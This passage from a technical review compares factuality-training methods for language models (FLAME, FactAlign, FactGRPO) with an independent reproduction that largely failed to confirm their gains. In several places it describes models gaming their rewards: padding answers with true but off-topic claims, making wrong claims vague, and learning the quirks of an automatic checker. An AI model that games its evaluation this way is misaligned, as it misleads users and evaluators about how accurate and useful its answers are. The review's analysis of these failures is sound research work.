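In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training on factuality pairs improved helpfulness, raising the win rate by nearly 14 points from the SFT model's 27.1 percent. Ordinary DPO raised it more, but used more than five times as many pairs. Answer length may also explain some of the gap, because the factuality-only model's AlpacaEval answers were about a fifth shorter than the ordinary DPO model's, and model judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Lin and colleagues do not report a win rate adjusted for length.

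Sorting the instructions seems to protect helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues skipped this step and built factuality pairs from every kind of instruction, precision on biographies rose from 45.0 to 46.8 percent, but the win rate fell from 51.7 to 46.8 percent. Without sorting, the model also learns from factuality rankings of responses such as bedtime stories, where factuality has little to do with quality.

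They also tried sorting individual sentences so that the reward would ignore those with no facts, such as "Of course", but precision on biographies fell to 42.9 percent and unsupported claims rose to 36.8 per answer. The sorting prompt had misclassified many sentences. In an answer about the Commodore 64 home computer, for example, it excluded "It was succeeded by the Commodore 128", which is a factual claim that needs checking.

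Some sample answers suggest how FLAME reduces errors without shortening every answer. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model from the ordinary pipeline wrote a detailed biography with many false claims, while the version trained with factuality pairs wrote a shorter one. Both wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a better-known actor. The shorter answer is probably more useful to someone asking about McAndrew, but a judge that does not check facts may well prefer the longer one.

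Meta's Llama-2-Chat shows how far helpfulness and accuracy can diverge. It beat the ordinary pipeline on 66.2 percent of AlpacaEval instructions, easily the best result in the table, but had the lowest precision on biographies, with nearly 44 unsupported claims in each. FLAME preserved helpfulness in a fairly simple research model, and Lin and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a trade-off would appear if developers built the method into training on the scale of Llama-2-Chat's.

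### Rewarding longer answers

To keep answers useful, Huang and Chen's method, FactAlign, judges whole answers by F1@100 instead of precision, which rewards a model for giving more information. Answers that score 0.75 or lower count as undesirable, so even an answer with no errors is undesirable unless it makes more than 60 claims.

The sentence-level labels are meant to keep all this extra text accurate. FactAlign applies the KTO rule twice, once to the whole answer and once to each sentence. Leaving out some weights, training tries to maximize

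$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,(r-z_0)\big) & \text{for desirable text}\\[4pt] \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r)\big) & \text{for undesirable text}\end{cases}\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\,|\,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\,|\,c)}$$

Here s is the text being scored and c is what comes before it, which is the prompt for a whole answer, or the prompt plus all the earlier sentences of the answer for a single sentence. r is the logarithm of the ratio h in the DPO loss, and z₀ is the model's average drift from its frozen copy, so text scores well only if it becomes more likely than that drift would explain. If "She was born in Ghent in 1902" gives the right city and the wrong year, the whole sentence counts as undesirable, and training makes it less likely in that position. Huang and Chen built on KTO because DPO would need two alternative sentences that follow the same opening. The sentence-level term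 has twice the weight of the answer-level term.

In each of the three training rounds, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 questions on each of LongFact's 38 topics. Huang and Chen mixed the resulting factuality data with UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences on many kinds of request. They applied the method to three small models: Gemma-2B, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and two finished chatbots, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3-8B. In the LongFact test, models are asked for as many details and examples as possible. In MT-Bench, models answer multi-turn questions and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

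| Measure | Gemma-2B | Phi-3-Mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact F1@100 | 61.7 → 86.5 | 66.9 → 82.3 | 80.0 → 87.3 |
| LongFact precision | 77.4% → 79.6% | 74.4% → 78.3% | 71.9% → 78.5% |
| LongFact claims per answer | 67 → 135 | 82 → 107 | 122 → 133 |
| Biography precision | 57.0% → 59.8% | 58.3% → 61.2% | 55.0% → 62.8% |
| Claims per biography | 27 → 52 | 37 → 50 | 51 → 56 |
| MT-Bench | 4.41 → 5.70 | 6.58 → 6.63 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

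Gemma's F1@100 rose by 25 points, mostly because its answers contained twice as many claims after training. Precision rose by only two points, and Huang and Chen also attribute the improvement mainly to recall. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average error rate gives a rough estimate of the unsupported claims in each LongFact answer, which rises from about 15 to 28 for Gemma. A reader would get far more correct information from the trained model, but also nearly twice as many errors.

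For Llama-3-8B, the estimated number of unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29, and the error rate fell by 23 percent in relative terms. Its precision on biographies rose by almost eight points. Llama-3-8B already wrote over 120 claims per answer before training, so it had little to gain by writing more, which may be why it improved largely through precision. Phi-3-Mini falls between the two, with about two more unsupported claims per LongFact answer than before training. The same training can thus make a model more accurate or just make its answers longer, depending on how much the model wrote before training.

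The MT-Bench scores support the claim that helpfulness did not suffer. The scores of the two finished chatbots changed by no more than a tenth of a point. Gemma's score rose much more, but that is weak evidence about factuality training, since Gemma had never had preference training and the general data alone would probably have raised its score.

Huang and Chen also removed parts of the method one at a time, training Gemma for a single round in each case.

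| Gemma-2B | LongFact F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before FactAlign | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| One round of the full method | 77.1 | 78.4% |
| Without sentence-level labels | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| Without factuality data | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| Without general data | 61.3 | 65.7% |

Training on general preferences alone made answers more informative but lowered precision by 7.5 points, much as ordinary DPO did to Llama-2's biographies. With the factuality data added, precision was 8.5 points higher than with general preferences alone and one point higher than in the starting model. FLAME's figures for biographies show the same pattern.

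Without the general data, the model did worse on both measures than before training. Huang and Chen found that it overfitted and often repeated itself. Amatya and colleagues also saw F1@100 fall when they retrained the model without this data. Precision dropped by four points without the sentence-level labels, so the answer-level labels alone were not enough to protect it. FactAlign's results seem to depend on the whole mixture.

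Huang and Chen could also move the trained model toward precision or recall by changing the mixture of answers labeled by each. Each measure was highest when all the labels were based on it. This gives a developer some control over the trade-off but does not remove it.

### Rewarding relevance

A longer answer with true claims can still fail to address the question. Chen and colleagues designed their reward for online reinforcement learning around this problem. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, and trained it to write out a chain of reasoning before each answer. Existing reasoning models had not done well on facts. DeepSeek-R1's average precision was about 10 points below that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below that of Qwen-2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained for mathematics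 and programming with too little attention to factual accuracy.

Their reward has one term for each of the ways in which a model might cheat:

- **Precision**, S/(T + 1), makes up most of the reward. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. It also gives a slight advantage to longer answers of equal precision, as Amatya and colleagues point out. One correct claim on its own earns 0.5, and 50 correct claims earn 0.98.
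- **Detail**, λ log(1 + S), counters the temptation to say only what is certain. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less. Going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds 0.65 before weighting, and going from 50 to 60 adds only 0.18.
- **Relevance**, μJ, guards against answers that are true but beside the point. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

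An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever its content.

For SFT, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and kept the answer with the highest precision for each. They then ran online training on about 4,000 other questions. The next table shows the results of their main model, trained without the detail term, on six test sets. These include the hard portions of FACTORY and FactBench, two newer collections of difficult factual prompts. The win rate is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4o preferred to those of the original Llama model.

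| Test set | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| FACTORY (hard) | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench (hard) | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Published average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

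Precision rose by at least 19 points on every set and by 23.1 on average, the largest gain in any of these three studies. The number of supported claims rose by 23 percent on average, but hardly at all on LongFact and FAVA. (The six starting figures average 24.1, not the reported 23.5, which would make the increase 20 percent.) The biggest change was on FACTORY, where the original model produced fewer than eight supported claims per answer.

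These gains are also larger than FactTune's on Llama-2-Chat, a finished chatbot. The error rate fell by an average of 42 percent here, compared with a third at best for FactTune. But the two experiments differ in more than the reward. Chen and colleagues' trained model reasoned before answering, while the original Llama model answered at once. They did not test a model that reasoned in the same way without being trained for accuracy. Their SFT stage, which both taught the reasoning format and selected for precision, accounted for 10.9 points of the 23.1-point gain. It also cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, but online training more than reversed that loss.

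The next table compares versions of the training by their average results over the six test sets. All the DPO and online versions started from the same SFT model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO on precision pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
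| Online, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three terms (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three terms (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

DPO, the offline method, nearly matched the main online model's precision (67.8 percent compared with 68.1), but its win rate for helpfulness was 16.6 points lower. Chen and colleagues credit the online model's advantage to both their reward and online training. Judging by their figures, the reward seems to matter more. Online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5 percent, 5.7 points above DPO, and adding the relevance term to the reward raised the win rate by another 10.9 points.

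The DPO baseline had no comparable term, since Chen and colleagues did not require the preferred answer in a pair to be relevant. Two years before the latest version of their paper, FLAME had shown how to add such a requirement to DPO by mixing in ordinary preference pairs and discarding factuality pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. An offline baseline trained this way might have kept much more of its helpfulness, so the comparison doesn't settle whether online training is necessary.

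The most accurate version in the table, which was rewarded for precision and detail together, is also the least helpful. It reached 74.5 percent precision and 38.3 supported claims, but its win rate was only 36.9 percent. Chen and colleagues found that its answers were full of general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Anyone who judged these models by claim counts alone would pick the wrong one. Even with the relevance term in place, a larger weight on detail brought the problem back. At λ = 0.1, the model made 88 percent more supported claims than the original, but GPT-4o preferred the original's answers more often than not.

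The main model's average win rate of 54.4 percent also hides some variation. It owes much to LongFact and biographies. On FAVA and Alpaca-Fact the result was close to even, and on FACTORY, the set with the largest gain in precision, GPT-4o slightly preferred the original model. (Amatya and colleagues found only small gains in precision and fewer supported claims, though with about a tenth of the training.)

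Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm the model's general ability to follow instructions, but all six test sets consist of requests for facts. A model could do well on them and still have become worse at writing a story or giving advice. FLAME and FactAlign offer better evidence, because AlpacaEval and MT-Bench include requests for writing and advice. However, FLAME's gains in precision were much smaller, and FactAlign's were modest.

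None of the three studies had people check the trained models' answers, as Tian and colleagues did for FactTune. Chen and colleagues cite the cost, but they did use different models to check claims in training and in the final test. A Llama model extracted and checked the claims during training, and the models that came with the original VeriScore did so in the final test. This guards against rewarding a model for learning one checker's quirks, but a model could still score well by learning to write the kind of claim that VeriScore's procedure tends to accept.

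## The case that the gains do not reproduce

The teams that invented the methods reported nearly all the gains described so far. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods and found that none matched its published results in full. The five were FLAME, FactAlign, FactGRPO, and two newer methods, KnowRL and FAITH, which train a model on short questions with known answers and reward some refusals. They first rebuilt each method in a setting close to the original. Then they trained the same model separately with each method and scored all the results on the same prompts.

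The published materials were often incomplete. The FLAME team had released no code, and the code for other methods sometimes differed from what the papers described. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about the discrepancies but had heard back only from the FAITH team when they wrote up their results. A failed reproduction can therefore mean either that a method does not work as reported or that the rebuilt version lacks something the original needed to work.

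### Each method in its original setting

The next table compares the published and reproduced precision of three methods. Each cell gives the baseline's precision, then the trained model's, with the relative change in error rate in brackets.

| Comparison | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME against ordinary DPO, biographies | 42.3 → 47.9 (−10%) | 51.6 → 54.2 (−5%) |
| FLAME against ordinary DPO, Alpaca-Fact | 41.6 → 48.7 (−12%) | 43.7 → 46.2 (−4%) |
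| FLAME against ordinary DPO, FAVA | 52.9 → 58.9 (−13%) | 51.5 → 50.9 (+1%) |
| FactAlign's released model against Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 71.9 → 78.5 (−23%) | 67.5 → 73.0 (−17%) |
| FactGRPO against Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 (−29%) | 35.8 → 36.9 (−2%) |
| FactGRPO against Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2 → 79.7 (−49%) | 61.9 → 64.7 (−7%) |

Amatya and colleagues retrained all four main versions of the 70-billion-parameter model in FLAME. They count its accuracy claim as reproduced because their FLAME model scored 54.2 on biographies, above the published 47.9. But their ordinary DPO model also scored far higher than the original (51.6 compared with 42.3), so FLAME's lead over ordinary DPO is the better measure, and it shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Most of that lead comes from avoiding the harm that ordinary DPO does, since their model after SFT on human answers scored 53.9,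 only 0.3 points below FLAME. Lin and colleagues had reported a gap of 3.2. The finding that ordinary DPO makes biographies less accurate reproduced closely, with a loss of 2.3 points compared with the published 2.4.

FLAME's claim to preserve helpfulness reproduced less well. The retrained model won only 37.7 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons with the ordinary pipeline, far below the published 51.2 percent. Adjusting for answer length raised the figure only to 38.6, so GPT-4's preference for long answers does not explain the loss. The model was already behind after FLAME's SFT stage, with a win rate of 19.3 percent, compared with 26.1 for SFT on human answers. In the original experiment, FLAME's SFT stage had been slightly ahead.

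The two SFT stages differed, however. Lin and colleagues mixed in examples of graded answers, which Amatya and colleagues left out of their version of FLAME's SFT data. Amatya and colleagues also had to replace both reward models, which were unreleased, and use a newer judge because OpenAI had retired the original. They say they cannot isolate the cause.

FactAlign's results depend on which model one tests. When Amatya and colleagues tested the model that Huang and Chen released, it beat its starting point, Llama-3-8B, by 2.68 points of F1@100 on 190 LongFact prompts, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 4.15. The model did become more accurate, with supported claims rising from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones falling from 14.7 to 12.0. The published gain in F1@100 was 7.3 points, but the two gains are hard to compare because Amatya and colleagues used a newly generated version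 of LongFact, which shifted absolute scores by about 19 points. The relative cuts in error rate are easier to compare and fairly close, at 17 percent in the retest and 23 percent in the published results.

When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with FactAlign, its F1@100 fell by 2.64 points. This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because they left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had already found that the method fails without it. Nobody in this exchange retrained the model on the full mixture. The new run does confirm the earlier failure over three rounds of training. Answers became shorter, from 705 words to 593, and less repetitive, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

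The FactGRPO run was much smaller than the original. Chen and colleagues trained every weight of the model for about 3,700 steps on 40 high-end processors. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps on two, and trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the fixed original ones. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, and the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Amatya and colleagues had predicted before the test that the gain would be far below the published one, and they present the result as a bound on what a tenth of the training achieves.

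### All five methods on one model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They asked each version for 495 biographies and answers to 253 Alpaca-Fact requests, and scored the results with VeriScore and web search. The next table gives the average claims per answer on the 490 biographies and 248 Alpaca-Fact requests that all versions have in common. An asterisk marks a precision that differs significantly from the untrained model's.

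| Training | Biographies: supported | Unsupported | Precision | Alpaca-Fact: supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 15.6 | 35.1% | 19.9 | 9.5 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 12.9 | 33.8% | 18.2 | 8.4 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 15.4 | 34.3% | 18.1 | 10.0 | 59.8% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 15.3 | 34.2% | 17.6 | 7.8 | 62.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 18.5 | 28.1%* | 20.8 | 12.3 | 58.2% |
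| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.2 | 37.4% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10.1%* |

No method significantly raised precision on biographies or Alpaca-Fact. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO all scored slightly below the untrained model on biographies and within about two points of it on Alpaca-Fact. FLAME's biographies contained 2.7 fewer unsupported claims but also 1.4 fewer supported ones, so precision did not improve. KnowRL made biographies less accurate.

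FAITH's figures are a poor measure of accuracy because the method taught the model to answer in about three words. Most of its Alpaca-Fact answers contained no claims, which counts as zero precision. Excluding them would raise its score from 10 to 78 percent.

Amatya and colleagues tested significance by drawing 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, comparing each trained model with the untrained one on the same resample, and correcting for the number of comparisons. Two improvements on long answers were significant, both on biographies and only after another model had removed claims irrelevant to the prompt. One was FAITH's gain in precision, though its answers averaged less than half a supported claim each. The other was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in F1@20, which was no longer significant when they increased K from 20 to 23.

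Amatya and colleagues also scored the models after SFT alone, to see what the later stage of training added. The later stage changed precision by less than three points for every method, and none of the changes were significant. They suggest that SFT already sets the format and length of the answers, which leaves the later stage little room to change anything the metrics measure.

### What the null result can rule out

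The test was sensitive enough to detect the largest published gains. It detected KnowRL's seven-point loss on biographies, so it would be very unlikely to miss a 20-point gain like the one Chen and colleagues reported. It could have missed smaller effects. On Alpaca-Fact, KnowRL's 3.6-point loss was not significant, and a gain of the same size presumably would not have been either.

Resampling the prompts also doesn't measure how much the result would change if someone ran the training again. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, except that they accidentally omitted the relevance term from their first FactGRPO run and repeated it with the full reward and the same data and budget. The two runs give a rough idea of the variation. Although the term contributed little to the reward, one model scored 36.0 percent on biographies, just above the untrained model, and the other scored 34.2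 percent, just below it. A gain or loss of a point or two on this benchmark is therefore probably noise.

A more serious doubt is whether training improved the models even on the rewards it targeted. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusting for length where they could. The FLAME model scored lower than the untrained model on FLAME's own reward, so its training failed at its immediate aim. The FactGRPO model scored higher than the others on FactGRPO's reward, but only because every other model failed the format check. Such results show that a particular run failed, but leave open whether a successful run would make answers more accurate. FactAlign is a better test because its model scored significantly higher on its own reward and still did not gain precision.

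The small training budget cannot fully explain the null result, because the gain from SFT was missing too. Chen and colleagues reported that SFT alone raised precision by 10.9 points on average, before any online training. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 released examples, but their model after SFT scored 35.3 percent on biographies and 61.6 on Alpaca-Fact, almost the same as the untrained model. The original gain may depend on the model's reasoning before it answers, and in the reproduction, 17 percent of the trained model's biographies and 40 percent of its Alpaca-Fact answers lacked the required reasoning format. Adapters may also learn less than full training does. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the missing SFT gain is the part of the null result that defenders of FactGRPO will find hardest to explain.

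FLAME had a different handicap. It relies on training a model on its own answers to factual questions, but for the common benchmark Amatya and colleagues reused the SFT data from their 70-billion-parameter experiment. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 therefore learned from human answers and from those of the much larger Llama-2, which is close to what the FLAME paper warns against.

Another team's results suggest that the gains depend heavily on where the training answers come from. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of DPO that ignores the wrong sentences in preferred answers and the right ones in rejected answers. Training on pairs of the model's own answers raised its share of correct sentences from 49 to 78 percent. Pairs from a different model, InternLM2-7B, raised it to only 59 percent. When the preferred answers came from a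 copy of Llama that could read a reference document, the share fell from 49 to 39 percent, a drop similar to the one in FLAME's pilot study.

The common benchmark also tests something different from what FLAME was designed to test. The strongest evidence for both FLAME and FactAlign came from comparisons with ordinary preference training, which can lower accuracy. Amatya and colleagues compared each method only with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's own preference training. They did not train a version on general preferences alone, and such a version might have been less accurate than any of the others.

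FactTune was not among the five methods, so the null result is not direct evidence against its claim, which started this literature. The null result also comes from training on broad collections of questions, whereas FactTune trains on biographies to improve biographies, which is an easier task.

### How the evidence source changes the score

The same answers can score very differently depending on which source the checker uses. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims by web search, then rechecked them with the same checking model against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for every model that wrote long answers, and the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1 percent to 14.0 percent. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. If an obscure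 scientist's Wikipedia article omits a prize that the university's website mentions, for example, a claim about that prize counts as an error.

The switch also moved FLAME and FactGRPO from just below the untrained model to just above it, and FactGRPO's gain was significant. That gain is a third exception to the null result, and this one does not depend on filtering out irrelevant claims. Training may have shifted the model toward the better-known facts that an encyclopedia records, which would raise a Wikipedia-based score without raising the share of claims that are true. If so, studies that score against Wikipedia, as FactTune and FLAME do, could report gains that a web search would not confirm. FactAlign's released model is a counterexample, since it gained 2.7 points of F1@100 with web search and 3.1 with Wikipedia.

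Scores for a model without factuality training vary just as widely between papers. On biographies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a precision of 25.9 percent in Chen et al., 30.3 percent in Gu et al., and 14.0 or 35.1 percent in Amatya et al. Comparing a baseline from one paper with a trained model's score from another could therefore show a large gain or loss where neither exists.

To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers behind the reproduction labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing what it had decided. They took 50 from each of the six models, balanced between claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed with each other on 78 percent of the claims they both labeled for web support. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections, finding support in the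 search results for about a third of the claims it had rejected.

This suggests that true precision is well above the reported figures. If the same rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, about 57 percent of its claims would be supported, not 35 percent. The checker would also understate differences between models. It would accept about 60 percent of supported claims and 2 percent of the others, so a real gain of five points would show up as about three. These figures are rough, because they come from about 200 claims in a sample balanced by design, and the error rates may differ between models. Still, they imply that the benchmark could make a modest real improvement too small to detect.

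Splitting answers into claims adds further noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. They also scored one model twice on 64 LongFact prompts with the SAFE-style scorer from the FactAlign experiment, and the two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points. Their paired tests reduce this noise but do not remove it.

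### FactTune in the hands of rivals

Several teams have run FactTune, or a close variant, as a baseline for their own methods. These runs show what happens when other people apply the recipe, but they are not formal replications, and a team promoting a new method has little reason to make an old one look good. The next table shows their results as relative cuts in error rate. In every run, the training and test prompts were of the same kind.

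| Run by | Model | Test | Precision | Cut in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B after SFT | 183 biographies | 37.9 → 41.6 | 6% |
| Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 183 biographies | 36.8 → 45.4 | 14% |
| Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44 biographies | 82.1 → 87.4 | 29% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44 biographies | 86.4 → 91.9 | 41% |
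| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 177 ANAH questions | 49.2 → 56.8 | 15% |

Precision rose in every run, which suggests that factuality preference training has some effect, but most of the error reductions are well short of the 58 percent that Tian and colleagues reported. The fairest comparison is with their results for a finished chatbot, whose errors fell by 33 percent on biographies in 2023 and by 21 percent in the larger test of 2024. Three of the five runs fall below the 21 to 33 percent range, one falls inside it and one exceeds it.

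Tian and colleagues applied the original recipe and cut the error rate by more than 60 percent. Lin and colleagues followed the recipe closely, with the same base model and a similar SFT stage, but their model gained two supported claims per biography and lost one unsupported claim. The tenfold difference between these results needs an explanation.

The two runs by Yuan and colleagues are the most favorable. For Llama-3, supported claims rose from 33.9 to 35.8 per biography while unsupported ones fell from 5.4 to 3.2, so answers became more accurate without becoming shorter. But the test covered only 44 people. If precision varies between answers with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, the margin of error is about four points either way, and the gains were between five and six points.

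Yuan and colleagues also trained on the same data with four alternatives to DPO, and the results depended heavily on the method. On Llama-3, two of the four gave gains of three to five points. KTO, which FactAlign builds on, left precision unchanged, and IPO raised the error rate from 13.6 to 17.2 percent. Ranking answers by accuracy evidently does not guarantee a gain, even on prompts like those used in training.

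Gu and colleagues used ANAH, a set of knowledge questions sorted by topic, and counted correct sentences with ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations in this kind of material. FactTune's score rose partly because the answers grew longer. Across the test, correct sentences increased from 461 to 657 and incorrect ones from 476 to 499. When Gu and colleagues scored the same answers with FActScore, precision rose only from 19.4 to 22.7 percent, a relative reduction of 4 percent in the error rate.

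Gu and colleagues also ran plain DPO using ANAH-v2 instead of FActScore to rank the training answers. Measured with ANAH-v2, 68.4 percent of the resulting sentences were correct, which cut the error rate by 38 percent. FActScore precision was 23.4 percent, less than a point above FactTune's. They conclude that the choice of ranking model has an obvious effect on the result. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that most of the additional gain came from using the same model to rank the training answers and grade the test.

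Kang and colleagues report no claim counts for their run, so the answers may have become shorter. The run is also not fully independent, since Huaxiu Yao co-wrote both papers. In their own method, the model checks and corrects each sentence as it writes, and the corrected answers are then used as the preferred ones for DPO. This reached 47.3 percent without any outside source, only slightly above FactTune's 45.4 percent.

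*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* reports a similar outside trial of FactAlign, trained as a baseline on about 2,100 LongFact questions. With both models always generating the likeliest next word, Llama-3-8B's precision rose from 79.5 to 83.1 percent on LongFact and from 55.3 to 57.6 percent on biographies. These gains cut the error rate by 18 and 5 percent. For Phi-3-Mini, the cuts were 14 and 10 percent. The LongFact result for Llama-3 is close to the 17 percent that Amatya and colleagues measured for the released model, so two outside teams have now measured a cut of about a sixth for Llama-3 on LongFact. The same paper left out FactTune because it would have required two million calls to GPT-3.5 on the LongFact data.

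### Whether fame explains the spread

The people in these tests were not equally famous. Yuan and colleagues drew their names from a poll-based list of the most popular people, and Tian and colleagues also chose well-known subjects. Lin and colleagues and Kang and colleagues used the 183 people from FActScore, whom Min and colleagues had sampled to include obscure figures as well as celebrities. This difference greatly affected the baseline. Before any factuality training, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 82.1 percent on Yuan and colleagues' list, about 75 on Tian and colleagues' subjects, and 36.8 on the FActScore list. The scorers differed in some details, but probably not enough to explain the 45-point gap.

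The relative cuts in error follow the same order and are largest for the most famous people. This may be because a model's drafts about lesser-known people are all poor, so ranking those drafts teaches it little.

Part of this pattern, however, comes from differences in the starting error rate. A five-point gain removes more than a third of the errors when the error rate is 14 percent, but only a twelfth when it is 60 percent. The gains in percentage points are much more alike than the relative cuts: 3.7 and 8.6 points on the FActScore list, 5.2 and 5.6 on the popular people, and between 4.7 and 8.3 for Tian and colleagues' tuned chatbot. By this measure, the training helped about as much with the mixed FActScore list as with the popular people.

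Other results do not fit the fame explanation. Lin and colleagues and Kang and colleagues tested on the same 183 people, yet their results differed by a factor of two. Chen and colleagues reported a gain of 21 points on biographies, although the untrained model scored only 25.9 percent, which suggests that many of the subjects were obscure. The apparent effect of fame may also come from other differences between the experiments, such as the starting model and the number of training pairs.

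A direct test would be to train one model and report its gains separately for each level of fame. Kang and colleagues sorted people into five groups by Wikipedia page views, but only to evaluate their system for correcting sentences during writing. That system had access to web evidence and was about as accurate for the least famous people as for the most famous. The result does not apply to FactTune, whose model relies on memory alone.

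### A replication that could settle the dispute

FactTune would be the best method to test first because it made the original claim, the October 2026 study did not test it, and its biography experiment needs only about 3,000 sampled answers and a 7-billion-parameter model. A team could train all the model's weights for the published length, use at least five random seeds, and confirm that the model from each run scores higher on its own reward before testing anything else. FactGRPO would need the same procedure with its full 3,700 steps, which would take much more compute.

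The most useful controls would use the same answers and training stages. In one, the team would pair the answers at random to measure how much of the gain comes from extra training. In another, it would rank them by general quality to test the claim that factuality data offsets the damage from ordinary preference training. The team would then compare each trained model with both its own starting point and these controls.

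About 500 people, spread evenly over levels of fame, would probably be enough for the test. If the difference between two models' scores on the same person has a standard deviation of 20 points, which is also a guess, around 350 people would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point gain. The team would check claims against both Wikipedia and the web, and report the numbers of supported and unsupported claims alongside precision. Because automatic checkers reject so many supported claims, human raters who do not know which model wrote each answer would also need to check a random sample from every model.

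If the published account is right, a finished chatbot should make at least a fifth fewer errors in every run without making fewer supported claims, and the human checkers should find a similar drop. If the sceptics are right, the gain should shrink to a few points, be positive for some seeds and negative for others, or disappear when the evidence source changes. The existing reruns of FactTune suggest a result in between, with a real gain of perhaps four to nine points on the task used in training.

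## Whether answers become more accurate or only shorter

Precision depends only on the ratio of supported to unsupported claims, so training can raise it by changing either count. Some changes help the reader much more than others.

### Three ways to raise precision

The model can raise the accuracy of the fictional sculptor's biography from 70 percent to about 85 percent by dropping doubtful claims, replacing wrong claims with right ones, or adding easy claims that are true.

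| Change | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6 | 70% | |
| Drop six doubtful claims, four of them wrong | 12 | 2 | 86% | Unsupported claims fall; supported claims stay level or fall more slowly |
| Replace three wrong claims with right ones | 17 | 3 | 85% | Supported claims rise by as much as unsupported ones fall |
| Add 20 easy true claims | 34 | 6 | 85% | Supported claims rise; unsupported ones do not fall |

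Real results usually mix these patterns. If S and U are the supported and unsupported counts before training, and S′ and U′ the counts afterwards, the ratio that determines precision changes by a factor of

$$\frac{S'/U'}{S/U}=\frac{S'}{S}\times\frac{U}{U'}$$

In Llama-2 biographies, FactTune increased supported claims by a factor of 1.4 and reduced unsupported claims by a factor of 2.6, compared with SFT alone. FLAME's gains on biographies were smaller, with 1.05 times as many supported claims as ordinary DPO and a reduction in unsupported claims by a factor of 1.23. In both cases, most of the improvement came from making fewer unsupported claims.

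The counts cannot fully separate the three routes. Correcting three mistakes gives the same totals as dropping three wrong claims and adding three easy ones, or as making three wrong claims vague enough to be supported. For example, if the sculptor's biography gives the wrong year of birth and the trained model writes only that she was born in the twentieth century, an unsupported claim becomes a supported one, but the reader learns almost nothing.

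### All-or-nothing rewards

The clearest case of omission comes from an online method, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FactGRPO, describe it in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They stored up to ten web pages for each training prompt. A second language model checks each answer against the most relevant passages. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

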